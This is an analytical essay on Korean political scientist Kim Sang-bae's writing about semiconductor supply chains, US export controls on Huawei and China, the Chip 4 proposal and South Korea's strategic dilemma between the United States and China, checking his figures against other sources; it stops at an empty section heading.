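# Kim Sang-bae on semiconductor supply chains and Korea's position between the United States and China

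## Kim Sang-bae and the chip dispute before 2022

Kim Sang-bae (김상배, or Sangbae Kim in his English publications) is a South Korean political scientist who studies how technology becomes a source of power between states. He has taught at Seoul National University since 2003. The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, lists his interests as cybersecurity, the US–China contest in information industries and Korea's diplomacy as a middle power, meaning a state too weak to set the international order alone but able to influence it through diplomacy and coalitions. South Korea's position is awkward for a middle power because it relies on the United States for its defence and on China as its main trading partner, and its semiconductor industry needs both countries.

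Kim treats semiconductors, or chips, as a problem of economic security, which means protecting a country's supplies, industries and technologies as part of its national security. In a 2022 article for *Trade & Security*, the journal of KOSTI, a Korean trade-security agency, he notes that the term is old. It gained its current importance when Donald Trump's first administration declared that economic security is national security. The Biden administration kept that position, and Korea adopted the idea after China, Europe and Japan.

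### From Japan's computers to the US–China contest

Kim came to the subject by studying Japan. After two degrees in diplomacy at Seoul National University, he earned a doctorate in political science at Indiana University in 2000 with a dissertation called "Wintelism vs. Japan". "Wintelism", a blend of Windows and Intel, refers to the dominance of Microsoft and Intel, whose operating system and processor nearly every maker of personal computers had to build around.

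In *Hardware Institutions for Software Technologies*, Kim (2002) asks why Japanese firms excelled in memory chips, flat screens and disk drives but failed in processors, operating systems and packaged software. Japan's government had used much the same tools for computer hardware and software. It picked target industries, ran joint research with companies, protected the home market and gave financial incentives. Kim explains the difference by "technological fitness", a country's ability to adjust its institutions to what a technology requires. Large integrated companies under state guidance suited capital-intensive mass production, where engineers could roughly predict the next step, but not software, where progress came from trial and error.

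The electronics company NEC was one of the losers. Its own computer standard had shielded it from foreign rivals for more than a decade, but its share of the Japanese market fell from 52 percent in 1992 to 29.9 percent in 1997, the year it gave the standard up. By then Intel held over 80 percent of the world market for processors, and Microsoft held about as much of the market for operating systems. In Kim's view, these products had become the rules that every firm entering the industry had to follow, so a competitor could not catch up just by matching their quality.

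That idea applies readily to chips. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Microsoft and Intel held something close to one, though they used it for profit. Kim's early work also helps to explain how the present supply chain arose. In *Explaining the Resurgence of U.S. Competitiveness* (2002), Kim and the Indiana political scientist Jeffrey Hart argued that American industry recovered from the Japanese challenge by owning open technical standards and contracting out much of its component production. A country that recovers this way keeps the designs but depends on factories elsewhere.

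Kim returned to the Japanese case in a 2007 book in Korean, whose title translates as *Standards Competition in the Information Age: Wintelism and Japan's Computer Industry*. He published a book on cybersecurity in 2018. His 2022 book on the US–China contest for digital hegemony is subtitled "the complex geopolitics of technology, security and power". His complex geopolitics adds global markets, cyberspace and the making of threats through language to the older geopolitics of territory. He was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022. In December 2024 he gave the lecture *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (2024) ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony") to a software-industry conference. At the time he also directed his university's research centre on future warfare and headed the Korean scholarly association for cybersecurity.

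### Who makes what in a chip

The United States leads in chip design, with companies such as Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD that own no factories, and in the software that engineers use to lay out the circuits. In the same issue of KOSTI's journal, Kim Dong-soo of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade writes that the US firms Applied Materials and Lam Research are among the leading makers of chipmaking machines, and that the Dutch company ASML is in effect the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Korean chip factories get about 30 percent of their equipment from the United States, 30 percent from Japan and 30 percent from Korea itself. The remaining 10 percent comes from Europe and includes ASML's machines, without which the most advanced production lines could not run.

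Japan leads in materials, such as the light-sensitive coating and the very pure hydrogen fluoride that factories use to shape circuits. Manufacturing has two main branches. Taiwan leads in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, chiefly through the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Korea leads in memory chips, which store data, while logic chips compute. Samsung and SK hynix design and make their own memory. According to Kim Dong-soo, combining design and manufacturing hurts Samsung when it tries to win foundry customers from TSMC, because chip designers hesitate to give their plans to a possible competitor.

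The chip industry ranks production processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. In 2022, Kim Sang-bae wrote that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could manufacture at 7 nanometres or below. He put SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 14 nanometres. That figure may already have been out of date, because Kim Dong-soo cites press reports from July 2022 that SMIC had developed a 7-nanometre process.

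These chokepoints differ in how long they last. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to Korea of hydrogen fluoride and two other chip materials, alarming Korean industry, which bought much of its supply from Japan. Kim Dong-soo thinks Korean firms can deal with such a shortage in a limited time through substitutes, domestic production or other suppliers, but he offers no comparable solution for dependence on ASML.

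### How a US rule applies to a Taiwanese factory

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. American controls also apply, in two ways, to some goods that never enter the United States.

James Kim, of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, explains in KOSTI's journal that a foreign product can fall under US rules if American components exceed a set share of its value, for example 25 percent. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, in which case this test alone would not cover it.

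The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a company made the product. The law firm Mayer Brown explained it in *Huawei's Supply Chain Faces New Challenges with US Government's Proposed Rule* (2020). A foreign item could come under US control if it was the direct product of American software or technology that Washington controlled for national security reasons, or if it came from a plant or machine that was itself such a product. Until 2020, whether the rule applied depended on why Washington controlled the American technology, how it classified the foreign item, and which country the item was going to, but not on who was buying it.

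Kim Sang-bae says that almost every chip in the world uses American source technology. If he is right, a foundry can hardly escape the second route by changing a supplier or two, and the United States can stop production even at a stage where its own factories are weak.

### The precedent: Japan in the 1980s

The US government had treated a foreign chip industry as a threat before. Je Hyun-jung, an official of the Korea International Trade Association, describes the earlier dispute with Japan in a newspaper column, *Challenges and Responses in the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Japanese firms dominated the market for DRAM, the main type of working memory, in the early 1980s, and American producers asked their government for import restrictions. The two governments signed a semiconductor agreement in 1986. A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned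 that American production capacity was slipping and that the country risked losing its technological lead. American pressure continued until US chips held 20 percent of the Japanese market in the early 1990s. Japan came to specialise in materials and equipment, and Korea and Taiwan took its former place in the chip market.

Kim uses this dispute to show that a lead in commercial technology can alarm a military. In his 2024 lecture he reduces it to two pairs, Japanese semiconductors against American missiles and Japanese submarine-silencing technology against American nuclear submarines. Both are examples of dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications. A company develops such technology for ordinary customers, and a foreign defence ministry then finds that its weapons depend on it or are vulnerable to it. Japan was an American ally throughout, so Korea has reason to notice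 that an alliance does not remove the worry.

The lecture also places the dispute in a longer series of contests over the leading industry of the day. Britain and the United States competed in electrical engineering and cars, the United States and the Soviet Union in space, aviation and nuclear technology, and the United States and Japan in consumer electronics, chips and computers. In *The Global Political Economy of Wintelism* (2002), Kim and Hart had already called the information industries the leading sector of the world political economy.

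It is less clear how far the Japanese case predicts the Chinese one. Je presents Japan's retreat from memory chips largely as a result of American pressure, whereas Kim traced its defeat in software to domestic institutions. The two accounts concern different products and may both be correct, but Je's implies that outside pressure can push a country out of an industry, while Kim's implies that much depends on whether Chinese institutions suit the technology. Washington's methods also differed, as it bargained with Tokyo over market share but came to rely on licences and blacklists with China.

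### The Huawei affair

These matters reached Korea through a dispute over telephone networks. The Chinese company Huawei led in equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile communication. US officials argued that Huawei's products could contain backdoors, hidden access points through which sensitive data would leak to China. In his KOSTI article, Kim describes national security as the pretext (빌미) Washington used to restrict imports and so check Huawei's technical advance. He focuses on how a contest over technology became an issue of cybersecurity and then of data security, and does not try to settle whether the backdoors existed. That omission matters because an ally deciding whether to buy the equipment would want to know. Kim gives a partial reason for it in *사이버 안보의 진화* (2023) ("The Evolution of Cybersecurity"), where he writes that investigators can seldom prove who did what in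 a computer network, so a government's account of a threat carries unusual weight.

US officials were already lobbying South Korea's three mobile carriers in 2018 as they chose their 5G suppliers, according to a Korea Times report relayed in VentureBeat's *South Korean carriers face 5G dilemma due to Huawei security issues*. Huawei was the cheaper option, and one carrier, LG Uplus, used its equipment. Washington later hinted to Seoul that it might reconsider sharing intelligence on North Korea, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea in a bind over Huawei* calls a veiled warning.

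The United States made similar demands of its partners in the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Kim, these governments joined the campaign, split over it and then united again. By 2020 the argument had widened beyond espionage. *Digital Entanglement* (2020), a study of Chinese equipment in Korea by the Washington think tank CNAS, presented control of communication networks as a contest between open and authoritarian societies.

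Meanwhile the dispute had moved from the equipment Huawei sold to the chips it bought. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. Huawei could still design chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and have them made abroad. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* explains that HiSilicon relied on outside manufacturers that used American technology, which US officials regarded as a loophole. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei's effort to replace American supplies was "still dependent on U.S. technologies" (quoted in Alston & Bird, 2020).

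On 15 May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce rewrote the foreign direct product rule, cutting Huawei off from TSMC. Its announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, said the aim was to restrict Huawei's use of American technology and software to design and manufacture its chips abroad. The rule now took the buyer into account. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"* explains that a company broke US law if it knowingly supplied Huawei with chips covered by the rule, even if it had made them outside the United States.

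Huawei could still look for chips that other firms had designed. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) tightened the rule again and withdrew a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings with the company. The State Department said, according to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*, that the change would stop Huawei from getting around the law with alternative production or off-the-shelf chips. Memory chips are typical off-the-shelf products, and Huawei was a major customer for Korean ones, so the rule also restricted Korean sales.

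The Trump administration also put SMIC on the Entity List, which hampered the most obvious Chinese substitute for TSMC. Beijing responded to US restrictions with funding and planning. The State Council issued a programme of support for the chip industry in August 2020, and the government published an implementation plan in March 2021. China was still far from the 70 percent self-sufficiency target set by its industrial strategy, Made in China 2025. It accounted for around 45 percent of world demand for chips and spent more on importing them than on crude oil.

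Kim Dong-soo doubted that spending would close the gap quickly. A state investment fund had already put 138.7 billion yuan into the industry in 2014 and another 204.2 billion in 2018, and many recipients had bought equipment without producing clear technical results. Kim Sang-bae was less sure that time favoured Washington. In his 2024 lecture he said that blockade had an adverse effect, because Chinese firms had learned inside an American-led system and sanctions gave them a reason to build their own.

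### Why buying equipment became diplomacy

A Korean carrier would once have chosen a 5G supplier on price, quality and compatibility with its existing network. Kim argues that the Huawei affair showed this could also be a foreign and security policy choice. The request to exclude Huawei came from the United States, which defends Korea, and China had its own means of punishing Korea for either answer.

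Events in Seoul largely support Kim's argument. CSIS's *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma* (2020), by John Hemmings and Sungmin Cho, reports that a Chinese government commission allegedly warned Samsung and SK hynix in June 2019 not to block trade with Huawei. Korea's science minister said Huawei's security should not even be discussed, because China was sensitive about it. Joselgina's *'Keep or Drop?' LG Uplus Caught in Huawei Dilemma* reports that in July 2020 the US government urged LG Uplus by name to stop using Huawei as a supplier.

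Neither answer fully suited Korean interests. Samsung competed with Huawei in network equipment and smartphones and stood to gain from its decline, but Huawei bought 17 percent of the electronic parts that Korea exported to China in 2019. Hemmings and Cho describe a presidential office that tried to keep a low profile. The carriers formally decided which 5G equipment to use, and two of the three had not adopted Huawei's. So the choice Kim has in mind was partly about how openly the Korean government should take a position. That question returned in 2022, when Washington proposed Chip 4, a semiconductor grouping of the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and this time companies could not settle it for the government.

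## How chip supply became a security question: Kim's 2022 analysis

In a December 2022 article for KOSTI, "Economic Security and Technology Alliances in the Age of Digital Geopolitics" (translated title), Kim argues that a chip supply problem can become a security matter but is not one by nature. He calls this type of problem emerging security (신흥안보), meaning everyday safety problems that grow and link up until they threaten national security. The idea of emergence comes from complexity theory, where it refers to small-scale interactions that together create a new order or pattern, as Kim explains in *The Evolution of Cyber Security* (2023).

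### From shortage to threat, and back

In Kim's model, a supply problem crosses three thresholds. It crosses the first, quantity, when disruptions build up into a different kind of problem. It crosses the second, issue linkage, when trouble in one industry spreads into finance, data, public health or critical infrastructure. It crosses the third, geopolitics, when governments begin to treat the problem as part of their alliances and rivalries. Kim's diagram puts chips at the economic end of this path with batteries, medicines, steel and food, so he intends the model for more than advanced technology.

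Kim uses the term "geopolitical feedback" (지정학적 되먹임) for cases when states deliberately use other states' one-sided dependence on a supplier. He writes that this dependence contains elements of "sensitivity" and "vulnerability". He does not define the two words, but they are standard in international relations, where Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye introduced them in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive if a supply cut-off hurts it quickly, and vulnerable if the cut-off still hurts after the country has had time to adjust. By these definitions, Korea was sensitive to Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip materials, and it is vulnerable to losing ASML's machines.

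Kim mentions the shortage of car chips as a case where a product that few people noticed became a national concern. He does not apply the model to it step by step, but it fits well. The shortage began without hostile intent. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, attributed it in 2021 mainly to unpredictable and rising demand during the pandemic. In February 2021 President Biden ordered a government-wide review of critical supply chains. In June the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force* (2021) presented the resulting measures as serving economic security, national security and union jobs at once, which is issue linkage in Kim's sense.

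The unplanned shortage then led Washington to put pressure on an ally's firms. In late 2021 the US Commerce Department asked large chipmakers, including Samsung and SK hynix, for supply-chain information that the companies considered confidential, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in *South Korea* (2023). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents the American industry, told the department that it would be "extremely concerned" if governments began to allocate supply.

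The controls on Huawei's chip supply took the opposite route. Huawei had no shortage until the US government created one by using foreign foundries' dependence on American technology. The chip case was feedback almost from the start, although the earlier dispute over Huawei's network equipment had followed the upward path.

The model is probably most useful for showing that the two cases call for different remedies. Stockpiles and extra suppliers help against an accident but do much less against a government whose rules reach all the alternative suppliers. The model is less useful for judging timing, because Kim gives no measure of when a problem has crossed a threshold. Biden issued his order while the car-chip shortage was still developing, and it is hard to say whether the shortage was already a security problem or became one because he treated it as one.

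### Kim and "weaponised interdependence"

The feedback Kim describes closely resembles an idea in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that because most traffic in global networks runs through a few hubs, a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

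Kim does not cite them in the article or use the word "chokepoint". He uses "bottleneck" (병목현상) to mean an accidental disruption, and 길목, a word for a narrow place on a route, to mean the point where the economy and security meet. The label "chokepoint" therefore comes from other people, though it fairly describes the feedback half of his argument.

Kim explains how a supply becomes politically important before anyone exploits it, which Farrell and Newman mostly leave aside. They are more precise about who can exploit it. For Kim, one-sided dependence is enough, but Farrell and Newman also require legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. This requirement helps explain how the United States could restrict chips it did not make.

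### Checking the figures

To show that American manufacturing is weak, Kim states that only 44 percent of production takes place in the United States. This is far too high as a share of world production. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2022 SIA Factbook* (2022) puts the American share of world manufacturing capacity at 12 percent, down from 37 percent in 1990. It also reports that American companies had 44.5 percent of their own capacity at home in 2019 and about 43 percent in 2021. SEMI's *More than half of American-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas* (2023) implies a share of 44 percent at the end of 2022. Kim most likely took a figure for where American firms manufacture and applied it to the whole supply chain.

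The correct figure supports Kim's argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that the United States carried out 47 percent of the world's chip research and development and 27 percent of its design, but only 12 percent of front-end fabrication, the stage that forms circuits on silicon wafers. This gives the United States strong reasons to bring factories home. Until it does, its power over other countries' production has to come from technology and law.

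Kim's figure of 14 nanometres for SMIC was out of date. Five months before his article appeared, TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022) reported that the analysis firm TechInsights had taken apart a Bitcoin-mining chip and found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights later compared the chip with TSMC's products, and its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* describes SMIC's jump from 14 nanometres to 7 in two years.

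Some specialists hesitated to call SMIC's process 7-nanometre. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, points out that two of the process's three key dimensions matched TSMC's 10-nanometre generation and the third was larger. A mining chip is also simple to make, and one such chip is little evidence of output or cost. But even on a sceptical reading, SMIC had moved well beyond 14 nanometres, which matters because Kim's forecast depends on how far China lags.

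Kim's statement that China accounts for around 45 percent of world demand is harder to judge because the share depends on what is counted. China had 34.6 percent of world sales in 2021, according to the American association's factbook. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES estimates that China's domestic market normally takes about a quarter of the world total, and reaches 34.6 percent by adding the needs of Chinese exporters such as Lenovo and Xiaomi. Including foreign manufacturers that assemble electronics in China would raise the share further. Jeong and Robertson (2023), in *Reshaping the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, find that China took 35.8 percent of world chip imports in 2021, or 54.2 percent with Hong Kong, though the combined figure may count some chips twice. Kim's figure falls within this range but is well above the 34.6 percent share of sales, which is the usual measure.

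Kim had good grounds for saying that China was far from its 70 percent self-sufficiency target. Chips made in China met 16.7 percent of the country's demand in 2021, according to the research firm IC Insights, cited in Shen's *China-based IC production to represent 21% of China IC market in 2026*. Foreign-owned factories in China accounted for much of that. The Hoover Institution (2023) puts the output of companies headquartered in China at about 6.6 percent of Chinese consumption.

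### Chip 4 and the CHIPS Act

Washington proposed Chip 4 in the first half of 2022. Each member would contribute its speciality, from American design and equipment to Korean memory chips. Kim remarks that "Fab 4" would be a more accurate name, since the aim was to cooperate in fabrication. Korea agreed to take part after some hesitation.

The stated aim was a stable supply of chips. Kim first accepts this as the main purpose, but a paragraph later he writes that the real intention was to check China. He reasons that China could not easily build an advanced industry if all four members withheld what they were best at. He also reports a suggestion that Washington wanted to keep Taiwan from drifting towards China. These are inferences from what the grouping could do, and he quotes no American document or official. The two aims are also compatible, because the American government had just been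 through the car-chip shortage and had its own reasons to want reliable suppliers.

Chip 4 achieved little. Senior officials from the four members first met by video in February 2023 to discuss supply-chain resilience. When the US Commerce Department listed its channels for international cooperation on chips in September 2023, it named talks with Korea, Japan, India and Britain and several regional forums, but not Chip 4. Washington had found ways to restrain China without the group. Triolo's account of the American measures that weighed most on Korean chipmakers, completed that November, covers limits on lithography machines, the October 2022 export controls and the conditions on US subsidies.

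The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 offered 52 billion dollars in subsidies to companies that built chip factories in the United States. Kim saw the money as meant to attract Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, and the conditions as the drawback. As he describes the law, a foreign company that accepted a subsidy could not make new investments or expand in China for ten years.

The final rules, published in September 2023, were less absolute. A recipient may expand the capacity of an existing plant in China by up to 5 percent if it makes advanced chips and 10 percent if it makes older types, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*. The allowance covers the ten years after the award, and only growth from added cleanrooms, production lines or other space counts towards it, according to *Frequently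 Asked Questions* from NIST, the agency that runs the programme. A plant that starts 1.2 million wafers a year could therefore add 60,000 wafers to its annual capacity over the decade, or 120,000 if it makes older chips. Recipients may not build new plants in China, except to make older chips sold mainly in the local market. The department can take back the entire award from a company that breaks the conditions.

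Under the subsidy rules, a Korean company could thus accept American money and still replace old machines in its Chinese factory with better ones. Export controls determined whether the better machines could be shipped to China.

### The rules of October 2022

Kim's discussion of those controls stops in August 2022. He reports that the Commerce Department was considering a ban on exporting to China software for designing chips at 3 nanometres or below, extreme ultraviolet machines, and the older deep ultraviolet machines. According to Triolo, the Dutch government had apparently already refused to let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC around 2018, after American pressure. Kim ranks the limits on ASML's business with China among the most effective measures.

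On 7 October 2022, more than ten weeks before Kim's article came out, the US government went much further with new export controls, which Kim does not mention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out a licence requirement for exporting the most powerful computing chips, as well as goods for supercomputers, to China. The new rules also extended American control over such items made in foreign factories.

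Other provisions concerned China's ability to make chips of its own. Suppliers needed a licence to send controlled goods to any factory in China that produced

- logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below,
- DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or
- NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

The bureau would normally refuse a licence if the factory was Chinese-owned and decide case by case if a multinational owned it. Americans also needed a licence to support production at these factories. Triolo writes that American toolmakers responded by withdrawing their staff from SMIC and from China's leading memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. Korean-owned factories narrowly avoided the same treatment through a temporary exemption.

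The aim had also changed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) notes that officials tied the rules to a speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Triolo contrasts this with the earlier policy of staying a certain distance ahead.

The October rules are a better example of geopolitical feedback than anything in Kim's article, because they exploited China's dependence on foreign machines and the engineers who maintain them. They also reveal a gap in his analysis, which placed the dispute in advanced logic chips and foundries, where Taiwan was most exposed. The rules also covered memory chips, which are Korea's main product and the business of its large factories in China.

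### The forecast

Kim predicted that China's technological rise would not be easy if Chip 4 and similar measures reorganised the supply chain around the United States. Falling one or two generations behind in chips would put China behind in artificial intelligence and cloud computing, and later in fields such as self-driving cars. China's economy would also suffer, because it could no longer grow just by adding labour and capital and needed innovation to raise productivity.

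Other researchers thought much the same at the time. Jeong and Robertson called the American sanctions a major impediment to China's chip industry. But in September 2023 Huawei released a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the processor was made despite controls on equipment that people had considered necessary. By then SMIC was producing a complex chip for a consumer product, which weakened the doubts based on the Bitcoin miner.

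Volume has been a bigger obstacle for China than technical ability. In August 2026 the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that China was short of 92 percent of the wafers it needed at 7 nanometres and below in 2025. The bank expects the gap to shrink to 34 percent by 2035, with monthly supply of 410,000 wafers against demand for 619,000. These figures support Kim's view that China's rise would be difficult, at least for the first few years. They are also evidence against a permanent blockade, since the bank assumes that Chinese supply will grow by 46 percent a year.

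The step from chips to artificial intelligence looks weaker. According to MERICS, the Chinese company Ant Group said in September 2024 that it had used domestic chips to develop ways of training AI models at 20 percent lower cost than with Nvidia chips. Companies can partly make up for weaker chips with better methods, which Kim's chain of consequences does not account for. In the 2024 lecture, he gave more weight to Chinese adaptation.

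### What complex geopolitics adds

Kim argues that all this requires complex geopolitics (복합지정학), an approach that also considers global markets, cyberspace and how threats are constructed. He insists that security's return to economic policy does not mean going back to the old way of analysing it.

Kim's main predictions about chips hardly depend on his additions to classical analysis. A classical analyst would also expect a leading power to deny key technology to a rival and press its allies to help, and would find Kim's reading of Chip 4 quite familiar. His attention to cyberspace also adds little to these predictions. Cyberspace matters for backdoors in network equipment, but a chip factory has a fixed location, and governments can stop the machines it needs at the border.

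Kim's account of how threats are constructed is more promising, and the inclusion of memory chips in the October rules is a fair test of it. YMTC had a very small share of the world market, and some observers put it eight years behind the leaders. Triolo reports that the reasons for including memory remained unclear and that many in the industry disputed them. If governments can perceive a threat before it is real, one would expect decisions like this. A classical analyst could reply that a state seeking the largest possible lead will naturally act before its rival catches up. Kim does not predict which technologies governments will come to treat as dangerous, as he would need to do to separate the two explanations.

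Kim's emphasis on linked issues leads him to suggest that the division of the chip supply chain may go together with a division of the internet into American and Chinese halves, the "splinternet". He points to August 2020, when the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced the Clean Network, a plan to keep Chinese products out of everything from mobile apps to undersea cables. China answered a month later with its own initiative on data security. Kim's approach gives a reason to expect a dispute over factories to spread to payment systems, online shopping and censorship, whereas territorial rivalry alone gives little. However, he presents the split only as a possibility and gives no date by which one could check it.

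Such a split would require Korea to choose between two internets as well as two chip supply chains. Kim doubts that a country can keep one foot on each of two platforms that are moving apart, and he ends the article by recommending a "skating strategy" of constant movement between them.

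## Korea's dilemma and Kim's advice, 2022 to 2024

The Korean chip industry was tied to both of Kim's platforms. In *Navigating Shifting Tides* (2025), Min Gyo Koo, who teaches public administration at Seoul National University, sums up Korea's traditional policy as "the U.S. for security and China for economy" and puts chips at around 20 percent of the country's exports. Koo thinks this policy became much harder to sustain as the US–China rivalry linked trade to security.

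### What Korea had at stake in China

China took 45.7 percent of Korea's memory chip exports in 2018 but only 31.7 percent in 2024, according to *An Analysis of South Korea's Global Competitiveness in Memory and System Semiconductors* (2025), from the state-funded Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP). ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* puts China's share of all Korean chip exports in 2024 at 32.8 percent, or 46.6 billion dollars out of 141.9 billion. The United States took 7.5 percent, which probably understates American demand, because much of the Korean memory in Nvidia's AI processors goes first to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with the processor.

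Koo mentions two causes of the fall in China's share other than deliberate diversification by Korea. American controls reduced what Korean firms could sell in China, and China invested heavily in older types of chips. China's share of global DRAM production capacity rose from 4 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2024.

Korean companies can redirect exports more easily than they can move factories. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, while SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Seungjoo Lee (2024), in *High technology and economic statecraft*, reports that Samsung has invested more than 33 trillion won in China and SK hynix more than 35 trillion. By Lee's figures, Samsung makes 40 percent of its NAND there, and SK hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM and 20 percent of its NAND. Other estimates for SK hynix are as high as 50 percent for DRAM and 30 percent for NAND.

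These plants also help explain why Korea, the leading producer of memory chips, gets most of its memory imports from China. KIEP reports that the share was 72 percent in 2024. Lee attributes a similar share in 2021 to the two Korean companies' own factories, so a good part of this trade probably takes place inside Korean firms.

Washington had leverage over Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China because they relied on American equipment. The US government exempted the plants from the October 2022 controls for one year. In October 2023 it replaced the exemption with validated end-user status, a standing permission that lets a named foreign factory receive controlled equipment without separate licences. Koo warns that the two companies might have to halt production lines in China if they lost access to American equipment.

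China had shown its own power over Korean business after Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American anti-missile system. It punished Korean retail, tourism and entertainment companies, at a cost that Lee puts as high as 17 billion dollars. The sanctions were informal, so Seoul had no official measure to challenge. Chipmakers also depend on Chinese materials. According to ITIF, 47.5 percent of Korea's rare earth inputs came from China in 2024, and Chinese exporters must name their customers to the government when they apply for a licence.

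### The Micron case

On 21 May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from Micron, the largest American memory maker, posed serious cybersecurity risks. It told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. Samsung and SK hynix, Micron's main competitors, were the obvious companies to take over its orders. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge the two firms not to fill the gap if China banned Micron.

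Extra sales would have helped the companies during a slump in the memory market. But they would also have made the ban almost harmless to China, and in May 2023 the Korean factories there still relied on an American exemption due to expire in October. If the companies held back, they risked angering Beijing and losing the orders to YMTC and CXMT, the Chinese memory makers that Washington was trying to restrain. In June the Chinese ambassador warned that Korea would regret betting on China's defeat, as Kim Chang-gyu recounts in the JoongAng Ilbo column *Surviving the chip war after being sandwiched*.

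The Korean government avoided a clear answer. A vice trade minister said in May that the companies would make their own judgement, much as Seoul had left the choice of 5G equipment to the mobile carriers. It is hard to tell from export totals what the companies did, because falling demand and prices were reducing the value of their sales anyway.

The case resembles the Huawei affair with the roles reversed. A government again used a cybersecurity argument that outsiders could not easily check. Kim's idea of geopolitical feedback concerns dependence on a supplier, so it does not fully explain this case. China was the customer, and its power came from being able to refuse a product that it could buy elsewhere. Korea is exposed to both kinds of pressure because it needs foreign machines to make chips and Chinese customers to buy them.

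### From straddling to skating

In his KOSTI article, Kim allows that straddling, which he calls a "two-legged operation" (양다리 작전), may work while the gap between the platforms is small, though he expects the gap to widen. He also calls the position an opportunity when the two powers are on good terms.

He contrasts this "static" policy with the "dynamic" one of skating, which he says Korea should understand through complex geopolitics. The image seems to be of a skater who stays upright by shifting weight between feet and would fall if they stood still while their feet drifted apart.

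He says little more about the strategy. Just before naming it, he calls for concrete thinking about what Korea should do as a middle power, but he does not list any steps, say which issues should move Korea towards one side, or explain how a government could tell that it had leaned too far. His 2022 book may develop the idea, but Korean web searches turn up no interview in which he applies it to Chip 4.

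Kim's argument for leaving the old position is stronger than the account of the new one. Lee describes the same problem as one of "strategic ambiguity", keeping security ties with Washington separate from business with Beijing. Both powers came to expect more cooperation than this policy could offer. China saw Korea as the weak link in the three-way partnership with the United States and Japan, while the United States considered Korea's policy less aligned with its own than other major allies' policies were.

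### Platform states

A year later, Kim explained more fully why the platforms were moving apart. In *플랫폼 국가의 부상* (2023) ("The Rise of the Platform State"), an essay for Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, he writes that Korean middle-power strategy had for a decade been based on a view of the world as a network. In this view, globalisation made states cooperative, so a country like Korea could look for niches and build coalitions. He now thinks a platform is the better comparison. Members of a platform bind themselves more closely to their own side, and its compatibility with anything outside becomes disputed.

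The owner of a digital platform has power because it designs the rules by which others deal with each other, and the platform becomes more valuable as more people use it. Kim had described something similar in his early work on Microsoft and Intel, but here he adds the role of government. He thinks regulators and large technology companies have come to depend on each other to a degree that many economists miss by treating them as opponents. Companies comply with the state to avoid punishment and to get its support abroad and privileged access to data and markets at home. The state uses them for its geopolitical aims. Kim calls this union of government and companies a platform state, drawing on work by Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler on "state platform capitalism".

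The United States regulates its companies fairly loosely at home and increasingly intervenes on their behalf abroad, while China controls its companies tightly at home and supports their expansion with state finance. Both try to draw other countries into their spheres of influence through infrastructure, finance and logistics, China through its Belt and Road programme and the United States through its Indo-Pacific alliances. Kim therefore expects competition between blocs, with supply chains forming around groups of states.

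Kim's essay is about digital platforms and applies only partly to chips. An app written for one operating system may not run on another, but most memory chips follow common industry standards, so the same DRAM can go into an American or a Chinese server. The main barrier between the two markets is legal, and a government can quickly raise or lower it by changing a licence rule or a procurement ban, as the Micron case showed.

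Kim ends the essay by complaining that the Korean government and industry both focus on the domestic market and miss the global trend. This seems a fair criticism of a debate about how to regulate search engines and shopping sites, but it is a poor description of Samsung and SK hynix, which earn most of their chip revenue abroad and have had to follow American export rules closely. The complaint might fit them better if Kim meant that companies treat foreign politics as a series of separate regulatory problems, but he does not say so.

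### The lecture of December 2024

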